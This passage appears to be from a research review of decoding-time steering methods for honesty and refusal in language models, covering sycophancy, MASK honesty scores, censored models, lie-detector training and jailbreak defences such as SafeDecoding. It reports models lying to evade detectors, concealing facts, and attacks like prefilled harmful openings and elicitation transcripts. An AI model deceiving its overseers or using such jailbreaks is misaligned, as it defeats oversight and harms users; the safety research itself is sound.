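This is the usual guidance formula, with the leading question as the reference. The strength α increases with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, and a plausibility constraint removes unlikely tokens. Finally, the method multiplies every token's probability by a number that depends on the question's emotional tone. As written, this step has no effect, because the number is the same for all tokens and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

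Zhao and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent on the adversarial questions from POPE, the yes-or-no test described earlier. The last column shows a version that uses the original neutral question instead of a machine rewrite.

| Model | Neutral question | Leading question | Leading question, steered | Steered with the original neutral question |
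|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 79.9 | 81.4 |

The method undoes nearly all the damage from the false suggestion. But asking only the neutral question would work almost as well, since steering scores just 0.4 points higher on average across all three kinds of POPE question and all five models. The unsteered models also sampled without a plausibility constraint, and in Yin and colleagues' experiments the constraint alone raised scores by more than a point on similar questions.

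The last column shows the best case for the contrast, with gains of 0.7 to 4.1 points over the neutral question. Some of this gain may come from the test's design. Every suggestion was false, so pushing away from the suggestion always pushed towards the truth, and a program that always contradicted the user would get every yes-or-no question right. Zhao and colleagues also tested correct suggestions and report that accuracy mostly held up, with small drops in some cases. This makes it less likely that the method simply contradicts the user.

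On MME, a broader test of image understanding, the method raised accuracy on neutral questions from 63% to 80%. The rewriting should leave a neutral question unchanged, which makes the two distributions identical and removes the contrast. Most of that gain must therefore come from something else, such as the constraint or an accidental change in wording. With leading questions, the full method scored 82%.

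Steering did worse on RealworldQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday scenes. All five models scored lower with steering than on the neutral question. CogVLM2, for instance, scored 63.7% on the neutral question, 9.2% on the leading one and 47.7% with steering.

These scores measure accuracy, but the design is close to an honesty test because the model's answer to the neutral question can stand for its belief. Zhao and colleagues found that a false suggestion changed that answer 46% of the time for Qwen-VL and 23% of the time for LLaVA-NeXT on the adversarial questions. Repeating this measurement with steering on would show whether models return to their own answers, including the wrong ones, or only move away from the user's suggestion.

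### Activation steering on MASK

Activation steering has produced much larger gains in honesty. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario has two prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They recorded the model's internal states as it answered and trained a simple classifier on them to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. When a token's internal state later falls on the dishonest side, their method moves it to the honest side.

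On Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% when the method moved states to a fixed target, and to 75.5% when it reflected them across the boundary. Herbster and colleagues had extracted the direction from the original model, but it also worked after fine-tuning on risky financial data had made the model less honest. The fine-tuning had lowered the score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection.

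The headline scores don't show how much of the improvement came from evasive answers, but another of their tests involves actions with consequences. In the game Among Us, impostors lie to avoid detection by their crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed target and to 80% with the reflection. The impostors' behaviour clearly changed, though they may have lied less often or just less convincingly.

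Smaller models gave mixed results. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Spreading the intervention over many layers, with the most weight in the middle, raised Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score from 20.8% to 38.0%. Steering at a single layer lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 models, from 27.0% to 24.4% for the 7B version and from 23.4% to 20.9% for the 14B version. On Mistral 7B, however, steering at a single layer worked better than spreading the intervention, with a score of 40.7% compared with 32.9%. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported results for the whole benchmark, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

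The drops on Qwen show that a difference between honest and dishonest examples doesn't always isolate honesty. Herbster and colleagues saw another sign of this on Llama. Internal states from ordinary questions often fell near their classifier's honesty boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the classifier had apparently learned something besides honesty.

Success with activation steering also doesn't guarantee that a contrast between outputs would work, because a model can represent a fact internally while giving it almost no probability in its output. In the second case of the invented example, where both distributions give the honest answer 0.1%, the model could still represent the truth internally.

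Prompting is a simpler comparison. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, which raised the MASK score by 12.2 points on Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points on Llama 2 13B. LoRRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a model's internal states towards honest ones, raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Guidance could amplify the instruction's effect by subtracting the outputs the same model gives without it, and testing this on MASK would take little compute.

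### Models that know more than they say

Some models conceal facts because their developers trained them to. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese open-weight models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They selected 90 test questions from 960 generated by GPT-5.2. They also collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and checked how many each answer stated or contradicted. Their main experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

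The censored models sometimes answer truthfully, so their output distributions contain honest answers. The choice of questions contributed to this, because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers to ones the models always refused. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model correctly revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%.

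Two methods that need no training also worked well. One filled the model's context with 16 truthful answers to other questions. The other removed the chat formatting and had the model continue a written transcript. In it, a "Chinese AI" evades the question, a commentator says that a more objective system would answer differently, and the transcript ends with the label "Unbiased AI". Both methods worked on much larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Activation steering was not among the most reliable techniques, and no technique removed every falsehood.

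The two roles in the transcript could provide the pair of distributions to contrast, one for the text after "Chinese AI" and one for the text after "Unbiased AI". Casademunt and colleagues sampled only from the second, which is like asking the neutral question in the sycophancy experiment. A contrast would have to improve on that, and it would also amplify any other differences between the two roles, such as length or tone. Some of the successful techniques had little to do with honesty. For example, filling the context with random chat made the answers notably more honest, perhaps because the censorship training is less effective in long conversations.

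Other researchers train models to be dishonest on purpose, so that they know what the models are hiding. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty techniques on a varied set of such models. The set included 32 models, according to the paper digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse than these simpler techniques, and none of the tested methods the digest lists reweights output probabilities.

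Herbster and colleagues attribute earlier weak results for activation steering largely to the examples used to find the direction and the choice of layer. They may be right, but they used different models and tests from the earlier studies, so their gains don't show which technique is best.

Testing on deliberately dishonest models raises a further problem, because a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that testing a deception detector requires clear examples of both honest and deceptive behaviour, and testing an honesty technique requires them too. Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of deliberately dishonest open-weight models, and report in their blog post *Did you lie?* that most showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model has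 lost the true belief, there is no honest answer for a contrast to recover, and we learn little about the technique from a failed test on that model.

Research on lie detectors suggests that a general signal of honesty is hard to find. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted. A difference between honest and dishonest distributions could be just as specific to the examples it came from. However, Casademunt and colleagues found that a censored model could judge its own answers almost as well as an uncensored model could, if the prompt presented them as another model's work. A decoder could use such judgements to choose among complete answers instead of comparing distributions token by token.

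### Staying close to a model that was honest

A method can steer outputs towards those of a model believed to be honest, instead of away from dishonesty. The best evidence for this comes from training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when developers use a lie detector while training a model. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples that pair truthful responses with deceptive ones. Human labellers can't easily recognise the lies, so the detector flags suspicious responses for them. The model can still get a higher reward by telling a lie that people like if the detector misses it, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the work by FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation where they carried it out.

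Training also included a KL penalty for departing from the original, honest model. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a weak penalty, almost all of the model's answers were lies that the detector missed. With an extremely weak one, its responses became repetitive because it had settled on a minimal pattern that got past the detector.

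The tilted distribution shows why the penalty has so much influence. In an invented example, the original model lies in 10% of its answers, and an undetected lie earns one point more than an honest answer. With a penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of lying by e², about 7.4, and lies 45% of the time. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and lies almost every time. Real training only approximates the best policy.

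A decoder could apply the same pull after training by interpolating between the two models' log-probabilities. Suppose that, given a single choice between truth and lie, the original model lies 10% of the time and the trained one 95%. An equal mixture lies 59% of the time, and giving the original model 80% of the weight lowers this to 24%. Interpolating would also shrink the trained model's other improvements, which are the reason to use it instead of the original.

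Cundy and Gleave's result supports choosing a reference for its honesty, but it comes from one training method and one detector setting. It also depends on the original model being honest in the situations that matter. Ordinary chat models often lie on MASK's pressure prompts, so a reference that is honest in everyday conversation could still make the output more likely to be a lie when a prompt pressures it to lie.

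## Costs in capability, side effects and computing time

Most of the experiments so far measured only the fault that a method was supposed to correct. But steering can change every token, so it can also affect a model's knowledge, refusals and speed. In April 2026, Si and colleagues tested prompting, activation steering and output methods for these effects, using the same tests for all three.

### One set of tests for every method

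The four models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, all open-weight chat models. The main tests were:

- **HarmBench:** 200 harmful requests, scored by the share the model refuses.
- **TruthfulQA:** the multiple-choice version described earlier, scored by MC1.
- **BBQ:** questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes.
- **MMLU:** multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.
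- **MT-Bench:** open-ended requests, with another language model grading the answers from 1 to 10.
- **Attacks:** HarmBench requests disguised by two automated jailbreak tools, GCG and AutoDAN, and scored by the share the model fails to refuse.

The output methods were DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, and ROSE, which contrasts two prompts. With DoLa, Llama 3.1 8B's TruthfulQA and MMLU scores stayed within half a point of the unsteered model's. On the 70B model, one setting raised refusals from 88.0% to 92.5% but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 41.1% to 38.2%.

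ROSE had much larger effects. It pairs the reverse prompt described earlier with a positive prompt, which asks for safe and honest answers, and computes

(logit under the positive prompt) − α × (logit under the reverse prompt).

Zhong and colleagues, who designed it, set α to 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

The table gives Si and colleagues' results as percentages, except for the MT-Bench scores. "Prompt" means the standard safety prompt for Llama 2 without steering. Si and colleagues didn't run the attacks on the 70B model because of the computation required.

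| Test | 8B alone | 8B, prompt | 8B, ROSE | 70B alone | 70B, prompt | 70B, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 30.7 | 36.1 | 44.8 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 53.1 |
| MMLU | 45.4 | 28.4 | 28.5 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 48.8 |
| BBQ | 83.7 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 94.8 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| Harmful requests refused | 90.5 | 97.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 |
| GCG attacks that succeed | 58.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 | – | – | – |
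| AutoDAN attacks that succeed | 71.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 | – | – | – |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

With ROSE, MMLU scores fell by 17 points on the 8B model and 15 on the 70B. Most MMLU questions have four options, so the 8B model finished only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Si and colleagues describe the effect of output methods on usefulness as "minimal", which is fair for DoLa and for ROSE's chat scores on the 8B model, but not for these MMLU results.

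### What the subtraction adds to the prompt

The prompt columns show that the subtraction doesn't cause all of this. ROSE's positive prompt has the same wording as the Llama 2 safety prompt, so comparing ROSE with the prompt alone isolates the effect of subtracting the reverse prompt.

On the 8B model, the safety prompt accounts for the entire MMLU loss. On the 70B model it accounts for about half, and the subtraction lowers the score by another 7 points. In at least some of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, the unsteered models already had the safety prompt. This may explain why ROSE barely changed their MMLU scores, from 47.7% to 47.9% for Alpaca 7B and from 43.8% to 43.9% for Vicuna 7B.

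The subtraction accounts for 9 of the 14 points gained on TruthfulQA with the 8B model and 10 of the 12 with the 70B. Those points may not reflect better knowledge, because they come from the same kind of scoring in which answer length produced most of DoLa's apparent gains. ROSE therefore needs the same placebo test.

The prompt alone made both Llama 3.1 models refuse more harmful requests, but ROSE's subtraction step more than reversed this increase. ROSE appears to have made the 70B model, the most capable in the study, more likely to answer harmful requests. That model refused 88.0% of them without steering, 97.5% with the prompt alone and 70.0% with ROSE.

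The likely cause is that the reverse prompt no longer works. Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE helped more when the reverse prompt did more damage, and Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are especially hard to elicit from Llama 3. The table uses invented numbers to show what ROSE does at α = 0.5 when a model can only refuse or answer a request and refuses with a probability of 90% under the positive prompt.

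| Refusal under the reverse prompt | Refusal after subtraction |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 47% |

In the first row, the reverse prompt draws out bad behaviour, so the subtraction makes the model safer. In the last row, the reverse prompt makes the model refuse even more firmly, so the subtraction removes refusals. In the middle row, the two prompts have identical effects, yet refusals still become less likely, because subtracting half of each logit halves the gap between the two options.

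The attack results are more favourable to ROSE. With ROSE, the 8B model refused 83.0% of plain requests, 86.0% of those disguised by GCG and 78.5% of those disguised by AutoDAN, so the disguises made little difference. The prompt alone gave better protection against GCG and much worse protection against AutoDAN. But Si and colleagues tested whether existing attacks transferred to the steered model, and an attacker who knows about the steering could design an attack to evade it.

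### What the scores can miss

Si and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, which includes "I cannot" and "I apologize" but also "illegal", "harmful" and "I must". An answer that gives harmful instructions and adds that they are illegal would count as a refusal, and one that changes the subject would count as compliance. Some of the refusals ROSE appears to miss may therefore be harmless answers that contain none of the listed phrases. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, avoided keyword scoring because models differ so much in vocabulary, and used a trained classifier to judge the meaning of each answer. Applying such a classifier to ROSE's answers would show whether they were harmless.

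Multiple-choice tests can fail in the opposite way, by giving a good score to a broken model. One of the activation methods in the study, designed to reduce bias, raised the 70B model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 72.2% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 9.0 to 1.8, near the minimum, because the model could hardly answer requests. On the 8B model, the same method raised the TruthfulQA score by 2 points while MT-Bench fell to 1.0. MMLU was also uninformative for Llama 2 7B, which scored 23.7% without steering, no better than guessing. The researchers used a bare question format with no examples, so the scores may partly measure how well a model copes with the format.

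ROSE's apparent benefit to watermarking may be another sign of damage. Developers can watermark a model's text by giving a secret set of "green" tokens a small bonus, then detect the mark later by counting them. ROSE increased the share of green tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 36% to 80%, which Si and colleagues treat as an improvement in the watermark's persistence. The increase may instead come from ROSE's formula, which subtracts part of each logit. This shrinks the gaps between tokens, so a bonus of fixed size has more influence on the choice. The highest shares in the study, above 98%, came from combinations of methods whose answers scored below 2 on MT-Bench.

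### How quality falls as the strength rises

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, measured the cost of stronger subtraction. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from a version of itself fine-tuned to remove its refusals and prompted to obey every command. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%.

On requests that the unsteered model had already answered safely, an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's in 64.5% of comparisons at α = 0 and in almost none at α = 1. Hu and colleagues conclude that intervening on every request disrupts harmless answers too much.

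The size of the collapse depends on the formula as well. Their method subtracts α times the reference's logits from the model's, as ROSE does, and the result can be rewritten as

(1 − α) × [model's logit + α/(1 − α) × (model's logit − reference's logit)].

The square brackets contain ordinary guidance with a strength of α/(1 − α). The factor in front flattens the probabilities, like a temperature of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, the guidance strength is 1 and the temperature is 2. At α = 0.75, they are 3 and 4. At α = 1, the rewritten form is undefined and only the difference between the models remains, so every token has the same probability wherever the two models agree completely.

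On harmless requests the ordinary model and the uncensored one should agree about most things, so full subtraction would damage those answers most. Hu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence against plain subtraction at high strength, but their formula has no plausibility constraint, and guidance with one might lose much less quality. The experiment also overstates the safety benefit, because an unreadable answer can hardly be harmful.

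CARE, the system they built in response, applies the subtraction only when it seems necessary. It withholds the latest 40 tokens of output from the user while a guard model checks the text. If the guard finds the text harmful, CARE deletes those tokens and generates them again with the subtraction applied, up to five times. The table shows the results.

| Method used after deletion | Harmful answers | Quality |
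|---|---|---|
| Sampling again, no steering | 10.06% | 58.3 |
| Subtraction, α = 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.7 |
| Subtraction, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.6 |
| Written self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0 |

Steering only where the guard flags the output preserves most of the quality, even at full strength. However, the most effective method prompts the model to criticise what it has just written, inserts the criticism into the text and continues from there, without altering the logits. The harm figures for all four methods are probably too low, because the guard that triggers the correction also scores the final answers, so harmful answers it can't recognise are neither corrected nor counted.

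Qi and colleagues also found large side effects from steering every request the same way. They extracted a model's tendency to refuse by comparing its output with and without the prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" Adding this tendency on every request made three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters refuse 48% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, compared with about 30% without steering. Subtracting the tendency reduced this to 15%, but the models also refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 97.5% compared with 99.5%.

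If the model would already favour a refusal without the extra prompt, their own method, AdaCD, adds the tendency to refuse that the prompt produces. Otherwise, it subtracts that tendency. This reduced refusals of harmless questions to 19% and left refusals of malicious ones at 99.6%. General usefulness, graded by GPT-4 on a five-point scale, rose from 4.43 to 4.49. SelfCD, an earlier method that always subtracts, lowered it to 3.88.

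### Settings that don't transfer

All these methods have an adjustable strength, and most have other settings too. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 questions that models had answered confidently but wrongly and 200 that they had answered confidently and correctly. Among the settings that preserved the required 97% of correct answers, the best gained two to four answers overall. With strong subtraction near the last layer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model kept only 1% of its correct answers.

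Activation methods have the same problem. Si and colleagues found that activation settings that worked on Llama 2 and Mistral failed on Llama 3.1. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five activation methods on three models and found that steering against hallucination also moved a model's political views, to the right in some models and to the left in others. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the desired effects and the side effects of activation steering generally grew together. The last two studies didn't test output methods, which need an equally broad comparison.

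A narrower use of steering shows that the costs can be small. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) tried to shorten the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. Their reference, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, reads the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under two prompts, one telling it to be brief and the other telling it to double-check everything. The method adds the difference between the small model's two sets of logits to the large model's logits.

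This shortened the reasoning by 31% and lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points across seven tests of mathematics, science and programming. As a control, Luo and Chen applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen tokens, which changed the length by only 1%, so the shortening depended on the content of the contrast.

The design avoids several of ROSE's problems. The formula adds one set of the small model's logits and subtracts the other, while keeping the large model's logits at full weight, so it doesn't flatten the output. A constraint limits the choice to tokens to which the large model already assigns high probability. The large model alone determines when the reasoning can end.

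A strength of 5 worked for this model and for two others from different families, although each used a small reference model from its own family. The margin for error was limited, since accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by 7.8 points at a strength of 10. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter reference model with a larger one at the same strength also lowered accuracy.

The effect on variety is less clear. *F5-TTS* (2024), a paper on a speech generator, treats guidance strength as a way to trade diversity for fidelity, and the same trade-off exists in image generation. With text, whether variety rises or falls depends on the formula, because standard guidance usually sharpens the probabilities and plain subtraction flattens them. Si and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues graded answers one at a time, so their scores don't measure whether a steered model would give the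 same answer to everyone who asked.

### Computing time

The main source of extra computing time is running a model a second time for every token. On Llama 2 7B, ROSE increased the average time for an MT-Bench answer from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds. Part of this increase came from longer answers, so the table gives the time per token where possible.

| Method | What it runs for each token | Time compared with no steering |
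|---|---|---|
| ROSE, 7B to 70B models | The model, twice | 2.0 times per token |
| SelfCD, 8B and 9B models | The model, twice | 2.0 to 2.1 times per token |
| DoLa, Llama 2 7B | The model once, with extra readings from its layers | 1.7 times per token |
| AdaCD, 8B and 9B models | The model, twice, for the first few tokens only | 1.02 to 1.05 times per token |
| DoubtLess, Qwen3 32B | The model once and a tiny model twice | 0.76 times per problem |

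DoubtLess's small model adds about 4% to the arithmetic for each token, but the method saves time overall because it makes the text shorter. Anchored Decoding, which also uses a small reference model, was about 1.1 times slower in one pairing of models, although He and colleagues calculated that it adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic. They attribute the rest of the delay to moving data and synchronizing the two models.

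Memory is a smaller problem when the reference is the same model, since both runs share one set of weights. ROSE raised peak memory on Llama 2 7B by about 4%. A separate reference model needs its own memory, and it usually has to come from the same family because the two models must share a vocabulary.

Several methods reduce the computing time. Some reweight only the first few tokens, because a refusal usually begins there. This saving may not be available for factual errors, which can occur anywhere. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe speculative contrastive decoding, which uses a small model's predictions both to speed up generation and to supply the contrast.

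Other methods add costs that counting model runs per token would miss. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a real image with a noisy one. Before writing anything, its system also uses one extra model to describe the image and another to judge whether the request is safe.

The computing power used for steering could also be used in other ways, such as running a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice their size, which need about the same computation per token. On nine tests from 2023, guidance was significantly better on two, significantly worse on two, and not significantly different on the other five. Guidance is therefore attractive mainly when memory is scarce, because the smaller model takes up half the space.

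### Who can use these methods

Few companies provide full logits, so outside users of most commercial models must rely on prompts. The company that runs a model could use steering to apply different rules to different customers and respond to a new jailbreak without retraining, and it could remove the steering if it caused trouble.

Guidance is already standard in image-generation products. *P-Guide* (2026) lists it as a core component of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and FLUX, even though it doubles the computation. The public evidence for language models comes from research experiments, almost all on open-weight models. We can't tell from these experiments how steering behaves with millions of users, or how it interacts with the filters and hidden prompts that surround a commercial model. A company could be using steering without having published anything about it.

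## Resistance to attack and to removal

Steering that works on ordinary requests may fail when someone sets out to defeat it. How it fails depends on what that person controls.

| Adversary | What they control | The assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The prompt | The model and the reference differ in the intended way on every prompt |
| A third party | A document the model reads | The document deserves extra weight |
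| A holder of the weights | The decoder | The steering is running |

Most published tests cover attacks by users on open-weight models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. They measure refusals of harmful requests, not honesty.

### Answers that have already begun

Some interfaces let users write the first words of the model's answer as well as the prompt. A model that would refuse a harmful request often complies if the user has already written a compliant opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence between the versions before and after safety training was much higher at the start of a harmful answer than later on.

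A refusal at the start of an answer is usually enough to make the rest safe. Before safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the figure to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model only to open with a refusal. People who write training examples rarely start to comply and then refuse, so the model gets little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

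A decoder can try to extend the effect of safety training to later tokens by using the model from before that training as the reference. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. For every token that was more probable before safety training than after it, they subtracted

α × (logit before safety training − logit after it)

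from the model's logit. This is one-sided guidance, since it lowers the tokens the earlier model favours and leaves the other logits alone.

Bach and colleagues tested steering by supplying the first four tokens of a harmful answer. These attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time without steering and 0.2% with it, but the test was mild. Attacks that supplied longer beginnings succeeded against the unsteered model 90.1% of the time, and the team didn't test steering against those. They also counted an attack as successful only if human raters gave the answer the worst of five harm scores.

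Most capability scores changed by about a point or less, but accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. The tests were mostly short-answer or multiple-choice, so they can miss damage to longer answers. On harmful requests, steering increased the per-token divergence from the earlier model, which had been between 0.5 and 1.8, to between 6 and 10. This is a drastic change, and samples of the steered answers would help show whether they were coherent refusals.

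### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, steered towards a safer version of the same model. To make this "expert", they collected the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and fine-tuned it on them, which took less than a minute. At each of the first two tokens, the decoder considers only candidates that rank highly under both models, and gives each one the score

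p + α × (e − p),

where p is its probability under the original model and e is its probability under the expert. The formula works on probabilities instead of logits, so it isn't a product of experts. At α = 1 the score is the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which extrapolates well past the expert.

Suppose a jailbreak makes the original model begin with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I", as in "I cannot", 5% of the time, while the expert gives them 20% and 75%. The scores are −1.2 for "Sure" and 2.15 for "I". A negative score can't be a probability, but this doesn't matter if the decoder always picks the token with the highest score.

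On Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weak safety training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence, and between 0% and 9% with it. On Llama 2 7B, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 4%. The MT-Bench chat score dropped only from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2, and generation took 3% to 7% longer. Using the expert for the whole answer cut Vicuna's score to 3.46 because the expert refused harmless requests too.

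The defence worked less well on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training, where attack success rates ranged from 24% to 100% even with steering. This fits the design, which can only promote a refusal that the original model already ranks fairly high.

Several of these attacks were tested on only 50 requests, so a measured success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The main score also counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, so it would wrongly count as safe an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies. Xu and colleagues found 31 such answers out of 250. The score can also count an off-topic answer as a success for the attacker, so they had GPT-4 rate the harm as well. On Vicuna, its average ratings with the defence were between 1.08 and 1.44 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

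### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Steering only two tokens should do little once an answer is under way, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) confirmed this in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. Their method steers throughout the answer. The reference model has about 1 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned it to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer. This model drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating each one separately.

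The decoder tracks how often it accepts the small model's drafts. Frequent agreement suggests a harmless request, so the decoder gives the small model little weight and chooses mainly from tokens that both models rank highly. If agreement over seven tokens is low, it gives the small model more weight and also considers tokens that only one model ranks highly. It uses the same scoring formula as SafeDecoding. On the Llama 2 models, the small model's weight α is 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Both values are below 1, so the decoder interpolates towards the trusted small model instead of extrapolating.

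The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the researchers supplied 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The last column is for large models that they fine-tuned in the same way as the small one.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative method | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 30.6 | 5.5 | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 10.3 | 26.7 |
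| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | – | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Longer beginnings were harder to recover from. On Llama 2 7B, the speculative method's failure rate rose from 3.6% when the beginning was 10 tokens long to 9.7% when it was 40. But the method reduced capability much less than fine-tuning did on Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on school mathematics was 81.8% with no defence, 75.2% with the speculative method and 10.3% after fine-tuning. On the three older models, generation was also 8% to 29% faster with the speculative method than with no defence.

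The ranking reverses for other attacks. On Vicuna, three kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded 8% to 18% of the time against the speculative method and 0% to 4% of the time against SafeDecoding. A defence's results against known attacks therefore don't predict how well it would do against a new one.

Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues combined activation steering with subtracting a distribution based partly on a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers. On plain HEx-PHI requests, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 49.1% to 3.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 59.1% to 34.6% for Mistral 7B. But Xu and colleagues measured a rate of only 2% for Llama 2 7B on the same benchmark with no defence. Different hidden instructions or scoring rules may explain the gap, so the size of an improvement depends heavily on how researchers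 set up the undefended model.

### Attackers who know the defence

Tests with attacks devised for the undefended model give little evidence of how the defence would hold up against someone who knows how it works. A search for a jailbreak usually stops once the model complies, so the prompt it finds may not affect the reference model. Steering can then defeat the attack because the two models still disagree. Someone attacking the combined system would look for a prompt that removes this disagreement. If both models are equally likely to comply, contrasting them has no effect, and if the "safe" reference is more likely to comply, the contrast helps the attacker.

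*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, calls resistance to attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient". It recommends adaptive attacks, which testers design for the particular defence. Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini supports this advice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that slightly changed attacks could get past many defences that had done well on a fixed set of tests.

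Bach and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng report no adaptive tests in their papers on the three decoding defences. Xu and colleagues expect new attacks aimed at their method. They suggest choosing α and the number of steered tokens at random to make it less predictable, but left this for future work. Tests of ROSE likewise used attacks transferred from elsewhere.

The low success rates are therefore evidence of useful protection against people who reuse known jailbreaks. They don't show how much effort a determined attacker would need. The proofs about trusted models hold for every prompt, including an informed attacker's, but the risk they allow can be large and grows with repeated queries.

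### Resistance lost while fixing something else

Steering for one purpose can also weaken a model's existing defences. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used activation steering to make models refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. They tested five ways of finding the steering direction on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the range across the five methods in the last column.

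| Measure | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answers | 84% | 88–94% |
| Safe responses to plain harmful requests | 97% | 87–98% |
| Safe responses to the same kind of request with a jailbreak | 55% | 25–36% |

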